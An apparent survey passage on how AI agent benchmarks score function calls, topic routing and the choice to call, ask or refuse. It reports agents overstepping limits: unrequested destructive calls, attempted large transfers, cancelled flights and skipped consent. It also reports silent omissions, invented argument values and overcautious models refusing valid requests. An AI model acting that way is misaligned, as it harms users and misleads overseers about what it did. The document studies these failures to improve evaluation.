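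An agent needs a way to indicate that no topic covers a request. In Agentforce, the hidden "off topic" category has no functions, so the agent can't act on a valid request that is put there by mistake. Testers don't necessarily need to collect off-topic messages to check this skill. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes making training examples from ordinary ones by removing the correct intent from the list given to the model and treating "out of scope" as the right answer. The same method would work for a test, though the results would probably depend on how closely the remaining intents resemble the missing one.

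An agent can identify the right topic and still be wrong to proceed with the request. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Response*, tested customer-service routing for a financial institution with five kinds of service. One version of their router picked the right kind 94 percent of the time but got the whole decision right in only 41 percent of cases. It forwarded 96 of the 126 requests it should have stopped, for example because the customer lacked permission. This version had not received the rules for when to stop. With those rules in its prompt, the same model got 95.5 percent of whole decisions right, so the 41 percent score mostly reflects missing information.

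### When a wrong topic causes other errors

Choosing the wrong topic does the most harm when only the right topic includes the function the agent needs. For example, the seven customers with a stolen account who ended up in the orders topic might have needed a function for locking the account that the orders topic lacks.

This puts a ceiling on function calls when each request needs a particular function:

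highest possible call accuracy = t + (1 − t) × s

Here t is the share of requests that reach the right topic, and s is the share of misrouted requests whose wrong topic also has the needed function. If t is 0.90 and topics share no functions, s is 0 and call accuracy can't exceed 90 percent. If s is 0.5, the limit rises to 95 percent.

Some wrong choices are therefore harmless. Kharrat and van Leuken put "find customer orders" in both the order-management and exchange topics. If a customer asks to see recent orders and the agent picks exchange, it can still make the same call and give the same answer. The topic score counts an error that the customer never notices. This holds only if the exchange topic's instructions don't interfere, for example by telling the agent to ask why the customer wants to return something.

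Gillespie and Perry measured how choosing a bundle first affects a model's choice of function. The model could pick more than one bundle, but its picks included the right one for only 83 percent of requests, and it couldn't correct the mistake in the rest. Its F1 was 48 percent, compared with 42 percent when it chose among all 584 functions at once and 52.5 percent when it chose from a shortlist of the 20 functions closest in meaning to the request, regardless of bundle.

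*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports a more favourable result for choosing in two steps. With 60 or more skills, accuracy was about 45 to 63 percent when choosing from a single list and roughly 72 to 85 percent when choosing a group first. The grouping probably explains much of the difference from the office catalogue. This experiment put similar skills in the same group, so the groups were easy to tell apart. The office catalogue has separate bundles for Gmail and Outlook, so the model has to choose between near-equivalents at the first step.

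Kharrat and van Leuken instead recommend that builders separate easily confused functions into different topics. This makes it easier to choose a function once the topic is right, but the agent has to tell the confusing cases apart when it chooses the topic. A builder could raise an agent's function-call score and lower its topic score by rearranging the functions, without changing the model.

### Does the score mean anything without topics?

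If an agent sees all its functions at once, testers could infer the topic from the function it calls. But "find customer orders" would match two topics, and a reply without a call might match none. Testers could also ask the model to name the topic as a separate exercise, but its answer may be a poor guide to what the agent does during a task.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, found a large gap between how well agents choose skills in a separate test and how often they open them during a task. Their agents saw the names and descriptions of all available skills and could open the full instructions for any of them while working. With only the relevant skills installed, agents opened 73.6 percent of those they needed. With 1,000 irrelevant skills added, they opened 27.4 percent, and in about half of the runs they opened none at all. When the same models only had to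 choose skills from this larger library, without doing the task, they picked 73.9 percent of the right ones. A separate topic test would therefore have greatly overstated how often these agents opened the skills they needed in practice.

Task success rates also did not reflect much of the problem. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81 percent of the needed skills when no irrelevant ones were installed and 31 percent when 1,000 were, but its task success fell only from 65 to 62 percent. It could often solve the task without the instructions. Skipping the instructions may be fine for a coding task, but it is riskier in a shop, where they might contain the refund rules.

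A topic score is most useful when the choice of topic controls which functions or instructions the agent gets, and when testers record that choice during the actual work. For other agents, it makes more sense to score the functions directly. The reference agent in CRM-Agent-Bench sends each turn to a part of the system with its own functions, but Banerjee and colleagues grade the resulting calls, replies and records rather than the route. This lets them run the same test on agents that have no topics.

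## How is a function call marked right or wrong?

Testers can compare a function call with a reference call, or they can run it and check what it returns or changes. Both methods usually mark a plainly wrong function as wrong, but they often give different results for smaller differences, such as a date in another format or a missing optional argument. The choice of method can change a score a great deal. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) marked the same outputs in two ways and got scores of 76.5 percent and 100 percent.

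### Five calls and five ways to mark them

Suppose the invented shop has a function that books a courier to collect a return, and a customer writes, "Please collect order 1234 on 9 December." The reference call is:

```json
{"name": "book_pickup",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "1234", "pickup_date": "2026-12-09", "email_label": true}}
```

The order number and date are required. The last argument controls whether the shop emails a postage label. It is optional, and the shop's software sets it to true if the agent leaves it out. When a booking succeeds, the function returns only the words "Pickup booked".

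Exact match requires the same function, arguments and values as the reference call. Syntax-tree matching splits the call into its function name, argument names and values, then checks each part against rules that can allow several values for an argument or let the agent omit it. Soft matching works the same way, except that text values are scored from 0 to 1 by how close their meaning is to the reference. Testers can also run the call and compare its result with the reference call's. A state check compares the shop's database afterwards with the state it should be in.

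Here is how the five methods would mark five calls, assuming that order 1243 also exists and that the shop's software understands both ways of writing the date:

| The agent's call | Exact match | Syntax tree | Soft matching | Execution result | State check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong function (get_order) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Required date missing | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
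| Wrong value (order "1243") | Wrong | Wrong | Partial credit | Right | Wrong |
| Same date as "9 December 2026" | Wrong | Right if the rules allow this format | High score | Right | Right |
| Optional email_label omitted | Wrong | Right if the rules mark it as optional | Right if the rules mark it as optional | Right | Right |

Exact match catches all three bad calls, but it also rejects two calls that would have served the customer perfectly well.

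Checking the execution result misses the worst error in the table. The courier will collect somebody else's order, but the function returns "Pickup booked" whether or not the order number is right. If it also returned the order number, this check would catch the mistake.

Soft matching can give the same call credit for the order number "1243" because it is close to "1234" and the schema defines order numbers as text, but a nearly correct order number is useless. Soft matching makes more sense for an argument such as the reason for a return, where "cracked screen" and "the screen is broken" should both count.

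The state check marks all five correctly, but only because this function changes the database. If the reference call were get_order, which only looks something up, the check would pass any other lookup, or no call at all. It can also be too strict about free text. If the shop saved the reason for the return, two good descriptions of the same fault would leave different records, and the check could reject one of them.

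### Syntax-tree matching on the Berkeley leaderboard

The best-known test of function calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public ranking of models run by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that no standard test existed before, partly because it is hard to judge whether a call is valid. According to *BFCL Audio*, Salesforce AI Research's announcement of a joint project with Berkeley, the BFCL team had trained its own function-calling models and needed a way to tell whether they were any good. The first version of BFCL introduced syntax-tree matching for this purpose.

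Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the benchmark, announced the current version, V4, in July 2025. V4 adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, and keeps the older tests of single requests and longer conversations.

In the single-request tests, the model gets one message and a list of functions, and writes all its calls at once. Some requests need one call, some need several, and some need none because no listed function is relevant. The syntax-tree matcher doesn't run the calls, so the test takes little compute and the functions don't have to work.

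A matcher's tolerance depends on how it handles values. The scorer in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), which covers 309 BFCL examples, converts the model's values and the reference values to a common form before comparing them. This kind of conversion can make the date in the table above match the reference, but only if its programmer included that date format.

Marking is also harder when a request needs several independent calls. If a customer asks about orders 1234 and 1235, the agent should look up both, in either order. The marking instructions in *UniACE* (2026) tell an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers against written criteria) to count the calls and then pair each reference call with a matching one, in any order. The judge may excuse a different number of calls if the model had a good reason to skip a redundant one. Fixed code would be stricter but would give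 the same verdict every time.

### How BFCL marks a whole conversation

For longer conversations, BFCL checks both the state and the results. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, read the checker's code in version 2026.3.23 and measured the data it uses. The test has 200 conversations, each in four variants, with eight simulated services such as a file system, a messaging app and a travel agency. The model can call 128 functions. All user messages are written in advance.

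After each user message, the checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The model passes that turn if both copies end in the same visible state and every result from the reference calls also appears among the model's results so far. The second condition covers lookups, which a state check alone would miss.

Extra calls don't lower the mark as long as the final state is right. A model that deletes a file and then recreates it, or reads the same inbox four times, gets the same mark as one that does only what the user asked. The checker also ignores some of the services' internal state, such as which folder the model is working in, so moving to the wrong folder goes undetected unless it makes a later call go wrong.

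Asking the user a question is riskier for the score. The scripted user never answers, so a model that asks "Shall I cancel this booking?" and waits has made no call in that turn. It fails the turn if the reference contains a call, which is the case for all but three of the 734 turns in the basic variant. In 322 turns, the reference includes a destructive action, such as deleting a file, sending a message or placing an order, without asking first. Two other variants reward asking for missing information, but no turn in any variant rewards asking for permission. A shop that taught its agent to confirm every refund could therefore lower the agent's BFCL score. In earlier work, Kovalenko and Redchych found that training a model to confirm before destructive calls lowered its score by about 1.5 points.

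Kovalenko and Redchych also built a stricter score from the same records. To find out what each function does, they ran it in BFCL's simulators and compared the state before and after. They found 49 functions that changed something. Two people and two language models then judged which of these were destructive, meaning they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. At least one of the four judged 24 functions destructive, and Kovalenko and Redchych counted all 24. Under the stricter score, a conversation fails if the model makes a destructive call that the reference doesn't include, or needlessly repeats a change that has a further effect each time.

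Here are six of the 13 models they tested, with average scores over the four variants:

| Model | Official BFCL score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B (Salesforce) | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| xLAM-2-3B (Salesforce) | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 21.2% | 19.2% |

Other models available today could score higher. Kovalenko and Redchych had a $100 budget for commercial models, so they left out the larger Claude models, and most of the open models they tested are small.

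The stricter score barely changes the order of the 11 open models, but it puts Sonnet ahead of Salesforce's larger model. In the basic variant, the Salesforce model made 48 destructive calls that the reference didn't include, and Sonnet made 17. The reversal doesn't depend on the broad definition of "destructive". In that variant, the Salesforce model fell from 77 points to at most 63 whichever annotator's definition applied. Sonnet scored 69 under the broadest definition and would score at least that under a narrower one.

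Many of the unrequested calls came when the model lacked the function it needed and used a destructive one instead. In the shop, that would be like cancelling an order because the model had no function for changing the delivery address.

Kovalenko and Redchych then replaced the silent user with one that answers questions by fixed rules. Haiku's average rose from 49.1 to 53.5 percent. Haiku received at least one answer in 101 conversations and passed 29 of them, compared with 11 of the same conversations when nobody answered. Scores hardly changed for models that almost never asked questions. So the official score understates the performance of a model that asks useful questions, by about four points in Haiku's case.

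It doesn't seem to hide much caution, though. Of the 800 conversations, 712 need at least one destructive call, and no model completed more than six of those conversations with the user's permission for every destructive call. Most of the models' questions were requests for clarification. Telling the models which functions were destructive made no measurable difference, although Kovalenko and Redchych didn't tell them to do anything with that information.

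One model, Phi-4-mini, scored zero in all four variants. BFCL's software found no function calls in its output, so the score may reflect how the software reads output more than how well the model calls functions. The same thing may have happened to Mistral-12B on Salesforce's benchmark.

### Marking one step at a time

Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025), in *CONFETTI*, built a turn-level test from 109 conversations written by people, who played both the customer and the agent. The conversations include customers who change their minds, give too little information or describe a problem without saying what they want. They contain 506 scored turns that call for a function. (A separate part of the test labels turns by type, such as asking or refusing.)

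CONFETTI uses soft matching for text values and requires an exact match for everything else. Even with this leniency, the best model, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored only 40.91 percent according to the paper's results table, or 40.01 percent according to its abstract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 35.46 percent. These models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Amazon built both Nova Pro and the test, although it published the data for others to check.

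Some of the calls marked wrong may not be real errors. The reference contains the calls that one annotator chose, but a sensible agent might gather the same information in a different order. In a turn-level test, the agent can't continue the conversation to show that its order also works.

Scores were much lower when a request needed a chain of calls, such as finding an employee's ID and then using it to look up their remaining holiday. For chains of two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.46 percent, Nova Pro 17.29 percent and Llama 3.1 405B 16.39 percent. All the other models scored below 15 percent. With three or more calls, almost every model failed in most cases.

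Much of this apparent weakness with chains is arithmetic. Alkhouli and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier calls and results before marking each step, then multiplied the scores for the steps. A model that scores 0.41 on each call would get 0.41 × 0.41 = 0.17 on a chain of two, which is almost exactly what Nova Pro got. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the same calculation predicts (0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12). A customer can therefore be much less likely to get what they asked for when a request needs two calls, even if the second call is no harder than the first.

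Supplying the correct earlier steps doesn't inflate the chain scores, at least if the whole chain has to match the reference, because a chain with a mistake in its first call fails even if every later call is correct.

### Which mistakes are most common?

The usual problem with a request that needs one call is a wrong value, but models may also make the wrong number of calls when a request needs several at once. IBM's 2024 results showed a gap between function names and arguments, and later tests give more detail about both kinds of error.

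*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes a system that writes function-calling tests automatically. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was given descriptions of seven sets of functions and generated requests for them, along with the calls that should count as correct. A related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then graded those reference calls. Function selection was fully correct in 77 percent of records, but arguments were fully correct in only 42 percent. No agent was tested, so these percentages measure only the quality of the reference calls.

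Wrong values were the most common fault in the arguments, and were the main problem in 223 records, compared with 44 for relevance, the next most common category. An LLM judge from another company also found wrong values to be the most common fault by a wide margin. The 42 percent figure looks worse than it is, because a record had to get full marks on six separate scales to count as correct. Only 1 percent of records got no marks for arguments.

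The figures are weak evidence about how an agent would respond to real customers, but they are more worrying for anyone who uses automatically written tests. If the reference call contains a wrong value, an agent that makes the right call will lose marks, and neither exact match nor syntax-tree matching will reveal the mistake. Karumuri and colleagues didn't have people check the grades, so it isn't clear how many references were wrong.

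Wrong values also cause most failures when one call depends on another. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) sorts failed calls in multi-step tasks into four types. Depending on the model, 67 to 81 percent of failures came from using a value that no earlier step had established, and another 18 to 33 percent from using a known value incorrectly. In the shop, the more common mistake would be calling check_return with an order date before looking up the order. Calls to invented functions made up at most 2.4 percent of failures. The models may still have chosen functions badly, because the four types don't include calls to real but unnecessary functions.

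For requests that need several different functions at once, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, counted errors on 200 BFCL examples. They trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, on three different collections of function calls:

| Training data | Correct | Wrong number of calls | Right number, but a wrong name or value | Unreadable output |
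|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen | 83.5% | 5.5% | 10% | 1% |
| Greenstein and colleagues' own | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| ToolACE | 55% | 36% | 7% | 2% |

The model trained on ToolACE failed mostly by making too few calls. Among answers with the right number of calls, all three models got a name or value wrong about 11 percent of the time, so almost the whole difference between them comes from how many calls they made. The ToolACE model has the fewest recorded errors in names and values because so many of its answers had already failed on the number of calls.

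An overall score would not show this gap. Across all the single-request categories that Greenstein and colleagues tested, the ToolACE model scored 77.8 percent and the APIGen model 77.1 percent, although they were more than 28 points apart on these requests. The gap would matter to a shop whose customers often ask for two things at once.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a small model got only one of 30 requests right when it had to call the same function more than once. It almost always made one call where two were necessary. The model also correctly made no call on all 30 requests where no function was relevant, but that may be less impressive than it sounds, because a model that makes too few calls has an advantage on requests that need none.

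A model's error count may also depend on how it produces its calls. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports an earlier BFCL result for requests with several calls. Models using a dedicated function-calling mode averaged about 77.5 errors in the number of calls, while models that wrote their calls as ordinary text averaged about 21.

Error counts from different tests are hard to combine because the tests classify errors differently. *PluginEval* (2026) puts each failed request into one category, so a request with both a missing call and a wrong date counts only once. *ParaRecover* (2026) uses 14 error types, of which the most frequent were arguments of the wrong type, invalid values, redundant calls and missing calls.

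### When a missing argument does no harm

Some recorded errors would make no difference to the user. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee trained a very small model to control a phone, with 15 functions for things like sending texts and taking pictures. On 965 test requests, it chose the right functions every time but matched the reference exactly in only 76.5 percent of cases. Most mismatches came from missing true-or-false settings, such as whether to place a call directly or open the dial pad. The phone app fills in "false" when the model leaves these out.

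They then marked the same outputs again with a rule that allowed for those defaults and let the model add or omit other optional arguments, which produced the score of 100 percent. The lenient rule didn't help every model. One that Google had trained for a different set of phone functions scored 17.2 percent under both rules because it chose the wrong functions. Marking outputs under both rules is an easy way to tell harmless omissions from more serious mistakes.

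The 100 percent figure is probably too high, though. The text of an SMS is an optional argument in this system, so under the rule as written, a call that sent an empty message to the right person would pass, even though the user would surely consider it a failure.

An optional argument can be essential to a particular request. In some Agent Seer scenarios, the user wanted to store data for a limited time, but the reference call left out the optional expiry setting, so the data would have stayed indefinitely. Similarly, leaving out the shop's email_label argument is harmless for most customers, but it would be a mistake if the customer had asked the shop not to email them.

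## How do tests check whether the agent should call, ask or refuse?

These tests label each turn with an action class, the kind of step the agent should take, and then check whether the agent took it. The main classes are calling a function, asking a question, refusing and confirming. Models that write excellent calls often make them when they should have asked or refused, and a state check can still pass those conversations.

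Suppose a customer of the invented shop writes, "Please collect my return on 9 December", and gives no order number. The agent should ask which order they mean. If it instead calls book_pickup with a made-up number, the call still has the right function and date and fits the schema. A function-call score may leave this turn out because the reference contains no call to compare, and a reply score can't be given because the agent wrote no reply. Testers can therefore miss the mistake unless they also mark whether the agent was right to call, ask or refuse.

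### Three ways to label a turn

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *FunctionChat-Bench*, sorted 200 agent turns from 45 Korean conversations into four types. An LLM judge passed or failed each turn using criteria written for its type, and a person corrected the judge's mistakes. Here are three of the eight models:

| What the turn calls for | Turns | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | Solar-1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
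| A function call | 70 | 96% | 97% | 63% |
| Reporting a function's result ("completion") | 71 | 99% | 92% | 77% |
| Asking for missing information ("slot question") | 36 | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Answering small talk or a request that no function covers ("relevance") | 23 | 96% | 61% | 13% |

On a separate set of 500 single requests that all needed a call, GPT-3.5-turbo had the best score of the eight models, 91.4 percent, and Solar scored 83.6 percent. A developer who looked only at calls would have chosen GPT-3.5-turbo and got an agent that failed to ask properly about four times in ten. Scores for the smaller groups are imprecise, since a single turn in the last row changes the score by more than four points. The judge also caught the opposite error, where a model asked for information it already had. One model repeated that the user wanted Junhyuk's birthday and then asked for Junhyuk's name.

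When an agent shouldn't make a call, the right reply depends on whether the user left something out or no function can do the job. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested the two cases separately, starting from requests written by people for BFCL. A language model removed one required value from some of these requests, and wrote related questions that the function couldn't answer. The tested model had four options: call, ask a follow-up question, say it can't help, or answer directly. A direct answer was always wrong, because every question needed a tool. For open models, Ross and colleagues measured which of four ready-made responses each model gave the highest probability, instead of having it write a reply.

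These are the choices of Qwen 2.5 72B on all 3,652 questions:

| Right response | Called | Asked | Said it couldn't help | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call (1,295) | 1,116 | 167 | 1 | 11 |
| Ask (1,062) | 365 | 684 | 1 | 12 |
| Say it can't help (1,295) | 478 | 599 | 56 | 162 |

The model asked for details in 64 percent of the cases where it should have, but replied that it couldn't help in only 4 percent of the cases where that was the correct response. It most often responded to impossible requests by asking for more details, which would waste a customer's time because no answer could make the request possible. Llama 3.1 70B made a call in 95 percent of the cases where it should have asked. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of three commercial models, chose correctly on 64 percent of a sample of 300 questions.

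Training can change this behaviour, but it can also make a model too cautious. After Ross and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to prefer the right kind of response, it declined in 66 percent of the impossible cases, up from 17 percent. But it made a call in only 77 percent of the cases that needed one, down from 97 percent. In the shop, nearly a quarter of customers who had supplied everything would get a needless question or refusal. The ready-made wording may exaggerate this drop, since the model's score for writing correct calls on BFCL hardly changed (62.2 to 62.5 percent).

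CONFETTI, Amazon's turn-level test, uses dialogue acts, which are labels for what a turn does in the conversation. Annotators gave each of 663 agent turns one or more labels: calling a function, informing the user, seeking information, rejecting the request, or something else. Claude 3 Haiku then labelled each tested model's responses, and a response counted as correct if any of its labels matched any of the annotators' labels for that turn.

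Alkhouli and colleagues also tested this classifier on the reference turns. It found 90.3 percent of the annotators' labels (recall), but only 67.2 percent of the labels it gave matched theirs (precision), for an F1 of 77.0. At least one label matched in 92.8 percent of turns, so a model that repeated every reference turn word for word would score only about 93 percent. The classifier's extra labels also make the marking lenient, because each one is another chance of a match.

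Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at about 73 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51 percent. The models often called a function when they should have informed the user or asked a question, and Llama did this most. They also informed or asked when they should have called a function. The label for seeking information covers both "Which order?" and "Shall I go ahead?", so the score can't show whether an agent asks permission.

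### How a wrong step can pass

In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied four action classes (call, ask, refuse and confirm) to whole BFCL conversations, with a leftover class for anything else.

Patil and colleagues designed BFCL partly to test whether models abstain when they should. Two of its four sets of 200 conversations give the model everything it needs. In the missing-parameter set, one user message leaves out a required value, so the model should ask for it. In the missing-function set, a function the model needs is absent for one turn, and Zhao and colleagues count refusing as the right step. The script supplies the missing value or function on the next turn, whatever the model did. BFCL's checker skips the turn with the gap because the reference has no calls there, so neither asking nor refusing earns credit directly.

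Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second score, Gold Action Recall (GAR):

GAR = conversations in which the required action class appears at any turn / all conversations in the set

Accuracy can be higher than GAR only if some conversations passed without the model taking the required step. The gap between the two is the smallest possible share of conversations that passed this way.

In one example, a user message leaves out a required value, and the model makes a call with the invented value "my_token" instead of asking for the real one. The next scripted message supplies the real value, the model uses it, and the final state matches the reference. BFCL passes the conversation, but the action-class check records a miss.

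Whether a guess affects a model's BFCL result depends on what the guess changes in the simulator. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) follows several models through a conversation in which the user wants 100 shares but doesn't say of which company. GPT-5.4, which had been told not to ask questions, tried to buy a stock called "PROM". The simulator rejected the order, nothing changed, and the model passed after a later scripted message named Apple. Qwen3.6-27B correctly guessed Apple and bought the shares straight away. When the scripted message then named Apple, the model had already bought the shares, so it made no call and failed.

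*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a third outcome. A model guessed that an unnamed company was Apple and added it to the user's watchlist, but the user had meant Zeta Corp. The model later added Zeta without removing Apple, an error that a state check could catch.

### What the action-class scores show

Zhao and colleagues tested 26 models. Here are eight of them, with GAR and accuracy for the two sets that withhold something:

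| Model | Accuracy, all four sets | Missing function: refused (GAR) | Missing function: accuracy | Missing parameter: asked (GAR) | Missing parameter: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70b (Salesforce) | 77.5% | 17.0% | 76.5% | 8.5% | 74.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 69.4% | 37.0% | 69.5% | 85.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.0% | 26.0% | 45.5% | 91.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.6% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 41.5% |
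| GPT-5 | 47.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% | 97.5% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3% | 3.5% | 42.0% | 76.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 66.5% | 45.5% | 85.0% | 39.5% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 24.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Salesforce's xLAM-2-70b has the highest overall accuracy of all the open and commercial models in the study. But its accuracy exceeds its GAR by 59.5 points when a function is missing and by 66.0 points when a parameter is missing. In the missing-parameter set, it passed 149 conversations but asked a question in only 17, so it passed at least 132 without asking anything. By the same reasoning, it passed at least 119 missing-function conversations without refusing.

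The pattern is common among models trained mainly to call functions, and it persists in larger models. All five xLAM-2 models, from one billion to 70 billion parameters, refused in fewer than 20 percent of the missing-function conversations, while their accuracy on that set rose from 35 percent for the smallest to 76.5 percent for the largest.

The gap runs the other way for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which asked in 91 percent of the missing-parameter conversations but passed only 45.5 percent. Its mistakes were often elsewhere, so more training in when to ask would do little for a model like this. On the two sets where nothing is missing, every model has a GAR of at least 77 percent and most are close to 100. These scores are weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that always makes a call would get full marks.

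All 13 general-purpose open models asked more readily than they refused. In one conversation about a car, the user told Qwen3-8B to fill up the tank without giving an amount, and it asked how many litres. In another, the function for filling the tank was missing, and the model skipped that part of the request without saying so and started the engine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking is close to ordinary conversation, whereas refusing goes against training that rewards calls. The When2Call results for Qwen fit this explanation. GPT-5.4, however, refused more often than it asked.

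Some models call the missing function anyway. In 72 of 78 audited missing-function cases, xLAM-2-8b called a function that wasn't on its list. Liu and Han looked for the same behaviour in seven other models and found it in only 5 of 343 attempts to change something. The fault therefore seems limited to certain model families.

BFCL has no reference turns for confirming, so Zhao and colleagues used τ²-bench, a simulated-user test of airline and shop service. Its written policy requires the customer's consent before every change to the database, but its scoring doesn't check for consent. Qwen3-14B obtained consent for 29 percent of its airline changes, yet 36 percent of all its airline changes were in conversations that passed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro always obtained consent on the airline tasks. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, which could have biased its own result, though it gave Gemini 3 Pro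 the same perfect score.

### Two attempts to change the decision

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changing the conversation could correct these decisions without retraining. One intervention, for models that stopped when they should have made a call, deleted the model's last message, added a summary of what its calls had done so far, and had the model try again. On ordinary conversations, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.5 points, barely changed GPT-5.4's, and lowered ToolACE-2-8B's by 21 points. ToolACE-2-8B was already making calls in every conversation, and the second attempt led it to make harmful ones.

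The other intervention dealt with calls that used a missing function or an invented value. In one version, the software withdrew the first suspicious call in a conversation and told the model to respond again without calling anything. ToolACE's refusal rate in the missing-function conversations then rose by 36 points. But accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and set, with GPT-5.4 losing 30 points on missing parameters. Among the open models, at most half of these retries came on the turn where the function or parameter was missing, and the rest interrupted turns that needed a call.

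In the other version, the software acted only on the turn with the gap and replaced the suspicious call with a fixed refusal. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, by up to 13 points. A shop couldn't copy this directly, because the software used the benchmark's answer key to identify the turn with the gap. But the result shows that some wrong calls harmed later turns, even though BFCL never marked those calls directly.

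### How far to trust the labels

Zhao and colleagues identify calls by their format, and questions, refusals and confirmations by particular words and phrases. This method can miss a refusal in unusual wording, which lowers GAR and makes the state check look worse than it is.

Each response also gets only one label, and refusing takes priority over asking. "I can't place the order without a stock symbol. Which company do you want?" would probably count as a refusal, and so as a miss in the missing-parameter set. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 appears to ask so rarely. Liu and Han found that it attempted a call that would change something on only 11.4 percent of the turns with a missing parameter, so it made such calls much less often than a GAR of 44 percent suggests.

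Counting a step at any turn has the opposite effect. If a model invents an order number on the second turn and asks about something unrelated on the fifth, it still gets credit for asking. When Zhao and colleagues counted only the turn with the gap, Qwen3-8B's rate of asking fell from 84 to 66 percent and xLAM-2-8b's rate of refusing fell from 10 to 4.5 percent. The main finding still holds, because a lower GAR widens the difference for xLAM.

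Two raters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.7, also audited 200 cases and agreed closely. Copies of the same model could easily share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

Liu and Han matched each turn that lacked information to the same turn in the complete version of the conversation. They kept 223 pairs in which the request would change something, such as placing an order. The model should attempt the change when the information is there and hold back when it isn't, and it can look something up first without penalty. Its score is the average of the two success rates, so a model that always acts and a model that always asks both get 50 percent. The test uses neither keywords nor any-turn counting.

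GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4 percent of the complete turns and held back on 78.0 percent of the incomplete ones, for a score of 80.7 percent. It ranked first of seven models on this score but sixth on BFCL's own score for the same conversations. BFCL's leader, Qwen3.6-27B, came fifth with 77.1 percent. The top six were within five points of each other, so their order isn't reliable, but the BFCL score was clearly a poor predictor of how well a model decides whether to act.

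A model that makes no call may still fail to ask for what it needs. An LLM judge found that 86.5 percent of replies without a call asked for what was missing or said that the function was unavailable. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) grades the questions more directly. Its judge receives a list of the values that testers withheld and checks whether the agent asked for them before making a call and then used the answers correctly. This requires a user who can answer the agent's questions, and BFCL's scripted user can't.

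### Does the step matter if the result is right?

There is a reasonable case for scoring only the final state. A customer whose parcel is collected on the right day has what they wanted, and an earlier failed call with a made-up number did them no harm. BFCL's developers seem to have taken this view. Liu and Han found that the developers added a check for the turn with missing information in October 2024, then removed it eight days later and said they would instead assess whether the model performed correctly once it had that information.

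A test can also require the wrong step. If the function for moving files is removed, a model can still copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. The user gets what they asked for, but under Zhao and colleagues' rule the model should have refused. Liu and Han replayed such workarounds in cases where the model had followed the reference up to that point. Between 14 and 24 percent of attempts reached the intended state, depending on the model.

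Asking does not always help either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four users chose 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed, whereas the agent completed the original request without asking a question. When agents asked about a requirement that the user had left out of an information task, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases. Among the models tested, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5 percent of attempts at such tasks.

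The argument is much weaker when an action is costly or can't be undone. BFCL's script always supplies the missing value on the next turn, but a real customer may not notice the mistake in time, and a stock order can't be recalled once it goes through. A good final state may also be due to luck. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *AgentAbstain*, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer when they should have stopped. The transfer failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low, so checking the account afterwards would have revealed nothing wrong.

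*AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one version and ask or refuse on the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 percent of pairs. Scores averaged 67 percent when a function was missing and 51 percent when a parameter was missing. This appears to reverse the pattern in Zhao and colleagues' results, but *AgentAbstain* accepts either a question or a refusal, so a model that asks when it should refuse can still pass.

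The models were no more careful when they could do damage. They correctly held back in 58.5 percent of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8 percent of those that only involved finding information. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

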